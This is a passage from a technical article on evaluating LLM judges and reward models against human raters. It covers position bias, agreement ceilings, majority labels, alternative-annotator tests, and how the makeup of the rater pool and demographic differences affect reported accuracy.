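For pairs, they consider plain accuracy suitable because the labels are "inherently balanced". When exactly half of the preferred outputs come first, plain accuracy and balanced accuracy are equal. But this balance depends on shuffling the answers. The invented judge from earlier matched the raters on 88% of pairs when their preferred answer came first and 68% when it came second. In a dataset that puts the preferred answer first nine times out of ten, its plain accuracy is 86%, while its balanced accuracy is still 78%, the same as with random order. The two rates are worth reporting separately even in shuffled data, because their 20-point difference measures the judge's position bias.

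Shuffling the order of the answers doesn't balance which chatbot wrote the better one. Suppose every pair sets a new chatbot against an old one, and raters prefer the new one 80% of the time. A judge that recognizes the new chatbot's style and always chooses it has an alignment accuracy of 80%. With the order randomized, its kappa is a respectable 0.60, because kappa corrects only for how often the judge chooses the first and second positions. Its balanced accuracy is only 50% if researchers calculate it by chatbot instead of by position, because the judge is right on all the pairs that the new chatbot won and none that the old one won.

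## How disagreement among raters limits the score

When 80% of raters prefer one output in a pair and 20% prefer the other, an evaluator can agree with at most 80% of them, because it has to choose one output. Pairs like this put a ceiling on alignment accuracy, which is the highest score any evaluator could reach with a given rater pool and set of pairs.

Researchers more often compare an evaluator's score with human-human agreement, the probability that two raters from the pool prefer the same output. An evaluator can exceed this probability without being a better judge than people are, because human-human agreement is usually lower than the ceiling.

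### The ceiling on one pair

Let $p$ be the share of the pool that prefers output 1. The best an evaluator can do is choose the more popular output, so the ceiling is the larger of $p$ and $1-p$:

$$\text{ceiling} = \max(p,\ 1-p)$$

Two raters drawn independently agree if both prefer output 1 or both prefer output 2:

$$\text{human-human agreement} = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

| Share of the pool that prefers the favoured output | Ceiling | Human-human agreement |
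|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 52% |
| 70% | 70% | 58% |
| 80% | 80% | 68% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The best evaluator always sides with the majority, while a randomly drawn rater sometimes belongs to the minority. If 80% of raters favour one output, the best evaluator matches a random rater 80% of the time, compared with 68% for one person's verdict. Voting gives people part of this 12-point advantage. The majority of three raters picks the favoured output 89.6% of the time and matches a fourth rater 73.8% of the time.

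The ceiling applies to evaluators that see only the prompt and the two outputs. An evaluator with information about the individual rater could exceed it by choosing different outputs for different people.

### Estimating the ceiling from human-human agreement

Few datasets have enough raters per pair to measure $p$ well. Average human-human agreement needs only two raters per pair, and it limits where the ceiling can lie. Suppose that raters come independently from one pool and never call a tie. If $h$ is human-human agreement averaged over a set of pairs and $C$ is the ceiling for the same set, then

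$$h \;\le\; C \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2h-1}}{2}$$

For the lower limit, take a pair on which a share $c$ of the pool prefers the favoured output, so that $c$ is at least one half. Subtracting human-human agreement from the ceiling gives

$$c - \big[c^2 + (1-c)^2\big] = (1-c)(2c-1)$$

which is never negative. It is zero only when the raters are unanimous or evenly split.

Solving $h = c^2 + (1-c)^2$ for $c$ gives the upper limit, $c = (1+\sqrt{2h-1})/2$, which is exact for a single pair. The curve flattens as $h$ rises, so by Jensen's inequality, a mix of pairs with high and low agreement has a lower upper limit than a set in which every pair has the average level of agreement.

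Zheng and colleagues did not calculate a ceiling for MT-Bench, but their experts agreed with each other 81% of the time when ties were excluded, which puts the ceiling between 81% and 89%. It would be 81% if the experts were unanimous on 62% of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, and 89% if they split 89 to 11 on every pair.

GPT-4's score of 85% falls inside this range. The score is higher than human-human agreement, but that doesn't show that GPT-4 judges better than people. GPT-4 could have reached it by siding with the majority more often than a single expert does, and a vote among several experts would do the same.

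The range is approximate, because the 81% and the 85% come from partly different comparisons when ties are left out. Counting a tie as a third verdict avoids this problem but widens the range. The ceiling then lies between $h$ and $\sqrt{h}$, because the square of the most popular verdict's share can't exceed human-human agreement on any pair. The experts agreed 63% of the time with ties included, so the ceiling is between 63% and 79%, and GPT-4's 66% could be well short of it.

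Calculating the ceiling directly from a few votes per pair overestimates it. If three raters vote on a pair that divides the rater pool evenly, they split 3–0 a quarter of the time and 2–1 otherwise. The majority averages 75% of the votes, although no evaluator could match more than 50% of the pool.

### How majority labels raise the score

Many studies combine several raters' votes into one label, which raises the highest score an evaluator can expect. The next table gives the expected score of an evaluator that always picks the output most raters prefer.

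| Share of the pool that prefers the favoured output | Scored against one rater | Against the majority of three | Against the majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| 70% | 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% |
| 80% | 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% |
| 90% | 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% |

In the 70% row, the evaluator gains almost 14 points although its choices and the raters' opinions stay the same. The extra votes make the label more likely to be the favoured output. With enough raters, its score approaches 100% on any pair that doesn't divide the pool evenly. Majority labels lower the score of an evaluator that picks the less popular output, from 30% against one rater to 16.3% against the majority of five on a pair split 70 to 30.

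The caregiver study's 81.3% measured the judge's agreement with the majority of three raters. If the raters voted independently, the judge's agreement with a randomly drawn rater could be between about 72% and 83%, depending on how the votes were divided.

A human baseline for majority labels depends on whether the rater being scored is on the panel. When raters split 70 to 30 on a pair of outputs, a rater on a panel of three matches its majority 79% of the time, because their own vote counts towards it. The same rater matches the majority of three other people only 61% of the time. An evaluator that always picks the output most raters prefer scores 78.4% against either panel, which is slightly below the human score in the first comparison and 17 points above it in the second. The second comparison is fairer because neither the rater nor the evaluator has a vote on the panel.

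### Scoring a person in the same way as the judge

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) applied this fairer comparison to software engineering, where researchers use judges to rate code and its documentation. The paper reanalysed three datasets: 1,163 code summaries with three human ratings each, 400 commit messages (programmers' notes on a change to the code) with six ratings each, and 124 pieces of code whose readability nine students had rated.

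The raters gave scores on five-point scales rather than choosing between paired outputs. He and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. On an ordered scale, alpha also penalises large differences more than small ones. Their figures are not alignment accuracies, but measuring alignment accuracy involves the same problem of choosing a human baseline.

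For each dataset, the researchers took the judge that the original study had found best and compared its ratings with the panel's median. They then compared each human rater's ratings with the median of the other raters' ratings. The table shows the results for ratings of how well commit messages explain the reason for a change. On the contested messages, the six raters' scores differed by at least two points.

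| Messages | GPT-4 with the panel's median | Human raters with each other | Held-out human with the others' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 400 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 200 contested | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

GPT-4 seems to outperform people when it is compared with how well the raters agree with each other. Compared with the held-out human, it scores slightly lower over all messages, and its lead on the contested messages falls from more than 0.2 to 0.06, which is not statistically significant. Over all items, the best judge from each original study scored below the held-out human on every criterion, though the difference in readability was not significant.

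Even this comparison can mislead on contested items, because the raters' own disagreement determines which items count as contested. Suppose that for each pair of outputs, 80% of the rater pool prefers the same one. Two raters from the pool label each pair, and researchers keep only the 32% of pairs on which the two disagree. On those pairs, the two raters never agree with each other, but a third rater from the pool always agrees with exactly one of them, and so matches a randomly chosen one of the two half the time. The third rater looks far more reliable than the first two only because the researchers used the first two raters' votes to select the pairs.

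He and colleagues checked for this effect by putting a person in the judge's place. On a small group of code summaries, all three raters gave different scores for how well the summary covered the code. GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the panel on these summaries was 0.43 higher than the held-out human's, for both Java and Python code. They then treated one human as the judge and used only the other two to select contested summaries and provide the target. The human judge led by 0.48 on Java and 0.39 on Python, while GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries and against the same two raters. Such a lead is therefore not evidence that a model judges contested items better than people do.

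Selecting only the items on which a panel is unanimous biases the comparison in the opposite direction, because it guarantees that the panel agrees perfectly. When the "unanimous" commit messages were selected without using the held-out person's rating, human agreement on them fell from 1 to 0.76 for explaining the reason for a change and 0.93 for describing the change. GPT-4's agreement was still significantly lower on both, so it does seem to agree with people less than they agree with each other on clear cases.

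The newer models Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 still scored significantly below the held-out human on every criterion over all items. CodeVisionary and SE-Jury, which each combine several model verdicts, scored above the held-out human on readability (0.52 and 0.46 against 0.40), but neither lead was significant in the main analysis. The students' readability ratings are also a weak basis for ranking judges, because the students agreed with each other so little (0.23).

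He and colleagues propose a single summary score, Human-Ceiling Agreement. It is 0 for a judge that draws its ratings at random from the overall distribution of human ratings, and 1 for a judge as close to individual raters as they are to each other. Items on which the raters agree count for more, so the contested messages in the table make up half of the dataset but receive 17% of the weight. Despite its name, the score can exceed 1, because a judge that stays close to the majority can be closer to individual raters than they are to each other. CodeVisionary, for example, reached 1.13 on readability.

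### The alternative annotator test

A held-out human also makes it possible to test formally whether a judge can replace human raters. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, recommend recruiting at least three people to label a sample of 50 to 100 items. The test then has four steps:

1. Set one person aside. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining people who agree with the judge and the share who agree with the excluded person.
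2. Calculate how often the judge does at least as well as the excluded person, and how often the excluded person does at least as well as the judge. An equal result counts for both.
3. Use a paired t-test to check whether the judge's rate is significantly higher than the person's rate minus an allowance, $\varepsilon$.
4. Repeat this for every person, with a statistical correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the people.

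Suppose Ana prefers output 1 in a pair, while Ben, Chloe and the judge prefer output 2. When Ana is set aside and compared with the judge, the judge agrees with both Ben and Chloe and Ana agrees with neither, so the judge scores higher. When Ben is set aside, he and the judge both agree with Chloe but not with Ana, so they tie. The judge ties with Chloe in the same way. On this pair, the judge does at least as well as every rater because it chose the output that most raters preferred.

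Calderon and colleagues prove that a judge that always gives the majority label does at least as well as each excluded person on every item. The test rewards the same behaviour as alignment accuracy, but adds a human standard for how much of it is enough.

The allowance exists because a judge is cheaper than a person, so a developer may accept slightly worse labels. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowdworkers. Nearly every model they examined passed on nearly every dataset when the allowance was above 0.3, and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05. A claim that a judge "passed" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the allowance.

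They tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompting. On MT-Bench, no model given a plain prompt beat any of the three experts, even with an allowance of 0.2. GPT-4o agreed with the majority on 68% of comparisons, counting ties, while pairs of experts agreed on 66%.

GPT-4o's failure doesn't show that it was worse than the experts. Each expert labelled only about 82 comparisons, and most comparisons had just two human labels. After the researchers set one expert aside, they usually had only one other label to compare GPT-4o and that expert against. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, inconsistent raters make the test harder to pass. But in their simulations, a judge could also pass by outperforming poor raters. They recommend reporting human-human agreement with every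 result and using a smaller allowance when that agreement is low.

The test also needs the same people to label many of the same items, which rules out datasets where thousands of people contribute a few votes each. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's label, and compares Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human and mixed panels. It repeats this on many random resamples of the items. The judge passes if, with 95% confidence based on the resamples, replacing a human label increases disagreement by less than 10%.

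Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, and in 95 when each used its best prompting method. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets. One image dataset came with correct answers, so the researchers could check the test against them. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the human raters, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

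Human agreement was below 0.2 on most of the datasets in which people compared the outputs of AI models. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass the test once human agreement fell below 0.1, because replacing one near-random label with another changes agreement little. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. MultiPref, a set of comparisons between chatbot answers, meets that standard with an alpha of 0.28, and replacing one human label with Gemini 3.1 Pro's raised alpha to 0.33.

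### Disagreement as error and as a difference in values

Whether a higher alpha is an improvement depends on why the raters disagreed. One possible reason is that one output really is better and some raters miss this because they are careless or lack the relevant knowledge. In that case, a 70–30 split means that 30% of raters got the pair wrong. If raters err independently, the majority of a large panel will nearly always be right, so the majority is what an evaluator should match. The ceiling on agreement with single votes then reflects noise in those votes, and an evaluator could judge better than the people who cast them.

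The other explanation is that raters want different things. Some people prefer a detailed answer and others a short one, and neither group is mistaken. If raters split 70–30 for this reason, more votes would measure the split more precisely but not remove it. An evaluator should aim to predict that split, but alignment accuracy gives it the same score whether it assigns the favoured output a probability of 0.7, which is correct, or 0.99. An evaluator trained to match the majority will also favour the same 70% of people on every pair of this kind.

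Omar and colleagues designed their test for the first case. In 49 of the 71 passes, the panel's agreement was higher with the judge's label than with the human labels. They treat this as a sign that the judge may be better than another person from the same pool. For studies of differing opinions, they offer a variant that fails a judge for raising agreement too much, because that would hide real variation.

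The majority label can be wrong even if every disagreement is due to rater error. If only 40% of the rater pool recognises the better output, perhaps because the worse one is longer and looks more thorough, the majority of five raters will be right just 32% of the time. Adding more raters lowers that percentage further, and no test based only on human agreement can detect the problem.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes of disagreement in two sets of human comparisons. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. They counted a pair as contested if raters disagreed about which output was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. Contested pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2.

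Zhang and colleagues developed a list of ten causes of disagreement and applied it to a sample of contested pairs from each dataset. A pair could have more than one cause. They attributed 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2 to the length and detail of the answers, 20% and 22% to ambiguous prompts, and 14% and 24% to factual mistakes or other errors in the answers. They concluded that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than careless rating.

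This is good evidence that error doesn't explain all of the disagreement, but it doesn't show how much of the disagreement is stable. The researchers inferred the causes by reading the pairs, and they agreed with each other only moderately, with a kappa of just under 0.6. Raters could have disagreed about a difference in length, but a rater with no firm view on length might choose differently the next day. Asking the same people to label the same pairs twice would help separate lasting preferences from noise.

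### How reward models treat contested pairs

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two outputs' reward scores should reflect how divided raters are. If raters split 70 to 30, the difference should be $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$, which corresponds to a probability of 0.7. Training on majority labels exaggerates this difference. A majority of three raters prefers the favoured output 78.4% of the time, so the model learns a difference of about 1.29. With larger panels, the learned difference grows towards that of a unanimous pair.

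Zhang and colleagues tested this on reward models built from Llama 3 8B, a small open model from 2024. One was trained to predict the combined helpfulness scores from HelpSteer2's raters. On 500 held-out pairs, the average difference between its scores for the two outputs was 1.57 when the raters agreed on a winner and 0.86 when most of them called a tie. The difference was 1.22 on contested pairs and 1.34 when raters had strong preferences in opposite directions, so the model's scores differed nearly as much on the most divisive pairs as on pairs with an agreed winner.

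Training on every individual vote made the Bradley-Terry models less decisive, including on pairs with an agreed winner. On MultiPref, the average probability the model gave its preferred output on those pairs fell from 0.79 to 0.67. Zhang and colleagues had more success with reward models that predict a range of scores for each output instead of a single number. These were better at telling contested pairs from agreed ones, an ability that alignment accuracy doesn't measure. They scored 0.16 higher on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

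The same problem affects judges. Zhang and colleagues found that judges consistently named a winner even when people were divided, and that this penalised chatbots for refusing unsafe requests or asking users to clarify ambiguous ones.

### When a rater would accept either answer

Disagreement can also arise when individual raters have no firm preference. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines items for which one person may consider several ratings correct. For example, a comment might be toxic under one reading of the instructions and harmless under another. Most studies make the rater choose one rating anyway. Guerdan and colleagues propose letting raters mark every rating they consider reasonable, and call the marked ratings a response set.

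Forcing raters and judges to choose one output can lead a developer to pick the wrong judge. In an invented example, raters see a clear winner in 60 of 100 pairs and find both outputs acceptable in the other 40, where they choose the shorter one if forced. Judge A agrees with the raters on all 60 clear pairs, and Judge B gets 10 of them wrong. Both judges also find both outputs acceptable in the other 40 pairs, but if forced, A chooses the longer one and B the shorter one. With forced choices, A's alignment accuracy is 60% and B's is 90%. With response sets, which let raters and judges mark both outputs as acceptable, A matches the raters on all 100 pairs and B on 90.

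Collecting more forced-choice votes would not reveal the mistake, because a 50–50 split could come from two groups with firm, opposing preferences or from raters who would all accept either output. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't distinguish such cases unless the task has an option for every combination of ratings that a rater might consider reasonable, with instructions on when to use it. When raters compare two outputs, a tie option can serve this purpose if the instructions reserve it for cases where either output would be an acceptable choice.

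Guerdan and colleagues found that judges selected with forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than judges selected with response sets, across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. The comparison measured performance against response sets, which favours the method that uses them. In a case study on toxic comments, the human data contained only forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how often a rater who answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". The judge that performed best changed with the rate they assumed.

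## How the choice of raters changes the score

Because an evaluator's score depends on whose preferences supply the labels, replacing one rater pool with another can reverse the order of two evaluators.

### A weighted average over groups

Suppose the raters fall into groups, such as experts and crowdworkers, or people from different countries. Let $A_g$ be an evaluator's alignment accuracy with group $g$, and let $w_g$ be the share of the labels that come from that group. Overall accuracy is then

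$$A = \sum_g w_g A_g, \qquad \sum_g w_g = 1$$

Each group's weight is its share of the labels, so a group that makes up half the raters but supplies 90% of the labels has a weight of 0.9.

In an invented example, group 1 supplies 80% of the labels and group 2 supplies the rest.

| Evaluator | Accuracy with group 1 | Accuracy with group 2 | Overall, as sampled | Overall, groups counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
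| A | 78% | 58% | 74.0% | 68% |
| B | 72% | 70% | 71.6% | 71% |

Evaluator A leads in the pool as sampled, and B leads if the groups count equally. They tie when group 1 supplies two thirds of the labels, because A's six-point lead there then balances its 12-point deficit in group 2. The right weighting depends on whom the raters represent. If four in five future users resemble group 1, the 80–20 weights give the right average, but they don't show how badly A does with everyone else.

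An evaluator can score lower with one group of raters because that group is more divided, so a lower score doesn't prove that the evaluator favours another group. Suppose 90% of group 1 and 65% of group 2 prefer the same output. An evaluator that picks it has an accuracy of 90% with group 1 and 65% with group 2. Picking the other output would lower group 2's figure to 35%, so 65% is the highest accuracy possible with that group.

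When the groups want opposite things, no evaluator can satisfy both. Suppose each group is internally united, and the two prefer opposite outputs in a share $d$ of the pairs. On those pairs, the evaluator matches exactly one group, so its two accuracies add up to 1. On the remaining pairs, they add up to at most 2. Over all pairs,

$$A_1 + A_2 \;\le\; 2(1-d) + d \;=\; 2 - d$$

If the two groups disagree on 30% of pairs ($d = 0.3$), an evaluator that always agrees with group 1 scores 100% with that group and 70% with group 2, while one that agrees with each group on half of the disputed pairs scores 85% with both. If group 1 supplies 80% of the labels, their overall accuracies are 94% and 85%. A developer who selects evaluators by overall accuracy will therefore choose the one that always agrees with the larger group.

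### How a rater pool becomes unrepresentative

Recruitment and screening narrow the pool of raters before anyone labels a pair. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test for sensitivity to the preferences of different groups and skill at spotting harmful outputs. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that Anthropic selected raters who wrote well, expecting them to have better judgement, and that another team relied on a "super group" of raters who agreed closely with experts.

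Selecting raters who agree with the researchers can raise an evaluator's score even when the evaluator hasn't changed. Suppose 70% of candidates share the researchers' preference on a pair of responses, and screening removes half of those who don't. The share rises to 70 out of 85, or 82%, so an evaluator that picks the response the researchers prefer gains 12 percentage points on that pair. Screening for other qualities may not have this effect. The screened InstructGPT raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a later group that hadn't taken the screening test agreed 77.3% of the time.

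A few people may also supply most of the labels. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (2024) warns that their individual habits can then look like differences between demographic groups. Suppose 20 people label a dataset and one supplies 40% of the labels. An evaluator that matches 60% of this person's labels and 75% of everyone else's has an overall accuracy of 69%, compared with 74% if each person counted equally. If that person is also the only rater over 60, the evaluator will seem to agree less with older people in general.

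The same raters can give different labels when their instructions change. Ouyang and colleagues told their raters to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. For a dangerous request, a rater might prefer the answer that complied when labelling training data and the refusal in the final evaluation. A reward model that had learned the training standard perfectly would lose accuracy when tested against the evaluation standard.

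Experts can differ so much from general raters that an evaluator trained on ordinary preferences is almost useless for predicting expert judgments. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, asked scientists to rate hypotheses that language models had written about questions from the scientists' own recent papers. Removing careless responses left 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 people. They then paired hypotheses rated by the same scientist and tested, on 5,000 pairs, how well evaluators could pick the one the scientist had rated more novel.

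The three leading reward models from the RewardBench ranking scored close to chance. AI judges that compared the two hypotheses directly reached 53% to 61%, but their preferences shifted when the researchers reworded the question. A reward model trained on the scientists' own ratings outperformed the judges by up to 27% and exceeded the agreement between reviewers. The result doesn't isolate the effect of expertise, because general reward models learn from people who chose the better answer rather than the more novel idea.

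When raters write their own prompts, different groups judge different pairs, which adds a further complication. This affects PRISM, a widely used preference dataset with detailed information about each rater. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,500 recruited participants, born in 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 chatbots. Up to four chatbots answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a sliding scale, without guidelines on what made an answer good.

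Participants chose their own topics, and the choices varied by group. Older people asked more about elections and travel, and participants in the US asked about abortion more often than those in any other region. If a reward model is poor at judging answers about abortion, it will be less accurate with Americans even if they have the same tastes as everyone else. But topics don't explain all the variation. Kirk and colleagues found that preferences still differed within clusters of nearly identical prompts from people of different backgrounds, such as one in which seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists.

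### When the same people supply the training and test labels

A reward model has an advantage if the people who label its test pairs also labelled its training pairs. During training, it learns what people generally like, but it may also learn those raters' particular tastes, such as a fondness for numbered lists. Learning these tastes helps it predict the same raters' choices on new pairs, but may make it worse at predicting other people's.

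Ouyang and colleagues measured this advantage for InstructGPT's reward model. They divided their raters into five groups, trained a reward model on labels from four of them and tested it on the fifth. They did this five times, using a different test group each time, with three training runs per split. The reward models predicted the preferences of raters in their training groups with 72.4% (± 0.4) accuracy and those of held-out raters with 69.6% (± 0.9) accuracy.

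The researchers call this 2.8-point decrease small, and it does show that most of what the model learned carried over to new people. But a decrease of that size can change which system scores higher. A reward model that beats a prompted judge by two points on familiar raters could lose by almost one on new raters if the judge's accuracy stayed the same. The paper's reward model agreed with familiar raters about as often as the raters agreed with each other, which was 72.6% of the time, but it fell three points short of that figure with new raters.

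The loss in accuracy could well be larger among raters recruited elsewhere. The InstructGPT raters worked on the same project, with the same instructions and a shared chat in which researchers answered their questions. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a separate group from the same suppliers without the screening test, and this group preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the original raters did. That result is encouraging for the finished chatbot, but it is weaker evidence about the reward model, because the largest InstructGPT model beat GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and a lead that large can remain after a change of raters that would reverse many closer choices.

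Researchers often test models on new texts rated by many of the same people who rated the training texts. In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) split five datasets of subjective ratings so that no text appeared in both the training and test data. The overlap in raters was still 85% to 92% in four datasets and 40% in the fifth.

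Xu and colleagues tested a model that received only a code for each rater and each text, without the text itself or any demographic information. It predicted ratings of how doctors communicate with patients better than a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on the texts and descriptions of the raters. They suggest that the model may have captured raters' stable personal preferences.

The reward model in the 2026 memory study also had this advantage because it had learned from the participants' own choices, which may explain part of its 13-point lead over a prompted judge. To estimate accuracy with new users, researchers need to test on people whose labels were not used in training.

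### Measuring agreement with real raters

Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) used PRISM to calculate accuracy separately for different demographic groups in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*. They converted each participant's ratings into pairwise preferences and checked how often each of nine reward models scored the participant's preferred response higher. For each demographic characteristic, they then subtracted the lowest group accuracy from the highest. The table gives this gap in percentage points for six of the nine characteristics, with averages calculated from the published figures.

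| Characteristic | Smallest gap of the nine models | Largest gap | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 | 16.1 | 11.6 |
| English proficiency | 4.2 | 11.1 | 7.7 |
| Location | 2.7 | 8.1 | 5.9 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 | 8.4 | 5.8 |
| Age | 1.0 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| Gender | 0.8 | 5.6 | 2.5 |

The gaps for religion probably look larger than they are. The difference between the best and worst groups grows with the number of groups, and small groups make it noisier. Suppose an evaluator has a true accuracy of 65% with every group, and each group contributes 300 independent comparisons. By chance alone, the best and worst groups would differ by about 8.5 points on average if there were ten groups, and by nearer 5 points if there were three.

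Li and colleagues found that the differences by ethnicity were statistically significant for all nine models, and those by religion and location for eight. However, the chi-squared test they used assumes independent observations. When a participant rates four answers to one message, the ratings produce six closely related comparisons, so the test overstates the certainty. The study is good evidence that a reward model's accuracy can vary by several points between groups of real users, but because the groups also wrote different prompts, it doesn't show how much of the variation comes from their preferences.

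*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) compared language models' labels with those of individual raters in several datasets. Within a dataset, different models tended to agree more with the same groups of raters, but the pattern changed from one dataset to another.

Reducing the gap between groups can make an evaluator worse overall. Li and colleagues retrained two reward models to give more equal scores to answers written from different groups' perspectives. For the model based on Llama 3.2 3B, the average gap over all nine characteristics fell from 5.5 to 3.1 points, but its scores in four categories of a general benchmark fell by 5 to 11 points. Accuracy improved for some poorly served groups and sometimes fell for well-served ones. The gap alone is a poor target because an evaluator that chose answers at random would have no gap.

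### How the pool affects the models people choose and train

Kirk and colleagues tested what happens when a small panel chooses one chatbot for everyone. They repeatedly drew panels from a sample of Americans that roughly matched the census, had each panel pick its highest-rated chatbot, and measured how well that choice suited the whole sample and groups within it. Panels of 100 men tended to make worse choices for the whole sample than mixed panels of 100. Panels of 100 white people appeared to make better choices on average, but those choices suited non-white participants less well.

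Participants would rate even the most popular chatbot highest only 45% of the time if they saw it beside three others chosen at random.

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studied how the choice of raters affects a model trained on their feedback. The study recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany, each of whom rated five responses for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. All the prompts came from one set about gender, whereas participants in PRISM chose their own topics. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher for emotional awareness than white participants did.

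The researchers then trained seven small language models on feedback from different groups. Text from models trained on women's ratings scored about 3.5 points lower for toxicity than text from models trained on men's. Training on ratings from liberals rather than conservatives, or from white rather than Black raters, raised emotional awareness scores by nearly 5 points. GPT-4o-mini scored the text. The researchers had found 85% agreement between its scores and experts' judgements, but they had not validated it against the ordinary people whose feedback they were comparing.

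People in the same demographic group often disagreed (Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44 within the groups), so demographic labels describe these pools only loosely. How the researchers combined ratings had a larger effect than whose ratings they used. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by 24.2 points, compared with 15.8 for majority votes. Using every rating provides about three times as many training examples, which can explain at most part of the difference, because averaging the ratings into one label per response still reduced toxicity by 22.9 points.

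### Inferring agreement from opinion surveys

Surveys can cover more people and topics than preference datasets, but they record opinions instead of choices between two outputs. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) used 493 questions from Pew Research Center surveys in the US. Seven reward models scored every answer to each question. Yang converted the scores into probabilities and compared them with how often people in 60 demographic groups chose each answer. On the resulting scale, 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the greatest possible mismatch. Yang also applied the approach to PRISM.

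The choice of reward model mattered more than the choice of demographic group. For PRISM participants as a whole, alignment ranged from 0.732 for Beaver to 0.930 for Pythia 7B. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian and Kirk, 2025) likewise found substantial differences between ten reward models with similar training objectives. Each model scored every possible one-token answer (a word or part of a word) to questions about values. A developer who wants to serve a group better may therefore gain more by changing the reward model than by looking for a group that suits the current one.

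Yang's seven models ranked the groups in a similar order. On the Pew questions, the average rank correlation between models was 0.67. A correlation of 1 means an identical order. The correlation was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.3 for ethnic groups. The models aligned best with people from the American South and people with less formal education.

These figures measure how close a model's probabilities are to a group's proportions, so they can rank models differently from alignment accuracy. Suppose 60% of a group chooses answer 1 and 40% chooses answer 2. Reward model X gives answer 1 a probability of 0.98, and reward model Y gives it 0.48. X is 0.38 away from the group's proportion and Y is 0.12 away, so their alignment on Yang's scale for ordered answers is 0.62 and 0.88. But X has an alignment accuracy of 60% and Y only 40%, because X gives the higher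 probability to the answer most of the group chose and Y gives it to the other.

The scale of the scores may explain part of the difference between models. A reward model whose scores are close together gives every answer a similar probability, which resembles the spread of answers in any group with divided opinions. This could inflate the model's alignment with such a group even if their preferences differ. It could also give divided groups higher alignment than united ones, and Yang's lowest-ranked groups included people with more extreme political views. Yang's results are useful evidence about which opinions reward models score highly, but they can't replace a test on pairs that members of each group have labelled.

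### Changing the text instead of the raters

Some research described as measuring demographic bias keeps the original labels and changes the wording of the comparisons. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used automatic rules for grammar and spelling to translate 1,843 comparisons from RewardBench into African American Language, a variety of English spoken by many Black people in the US and Canada. All 17 reward models they tested were less accurate on the translated pairs, by an average of 4 points. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models.

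This shows that the models matched the same labels less often when the dialect changed. It doesn't show how often the models agree with Black raters, because no speakers of the dialect labelled the translated pairs. Some of the original labels didn't come from people, since RewardBench sometimes treats a stronger model's response as the preferred one.

Unnatural translations may also have contributed to the drop. In an earlier evaluation of the spelling rules, speakers rated the results 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. Mire and colleagues scored dialect and mainstream versions of the same texts, and all 17 models preferred mainstream English when the translations were automatic, but only six did when people had written and translated the texts. These results are hard to compare because the human-written texts had no prompts, but they suggest that the models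 were reacting partly to awkward wording.

A bias in a reward model's scores doesn't always affect its accuracy. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) tested Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B on identical responses to prompts that differed only in the race or gender of the person mentioned. Scores were systematically higher when that person was white or male. But a reward model picks whichever of two responses scores higher, so this bias can affect alignment accuracy only if it raises one response's score more than the other's.

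### A trained pool or a representative one

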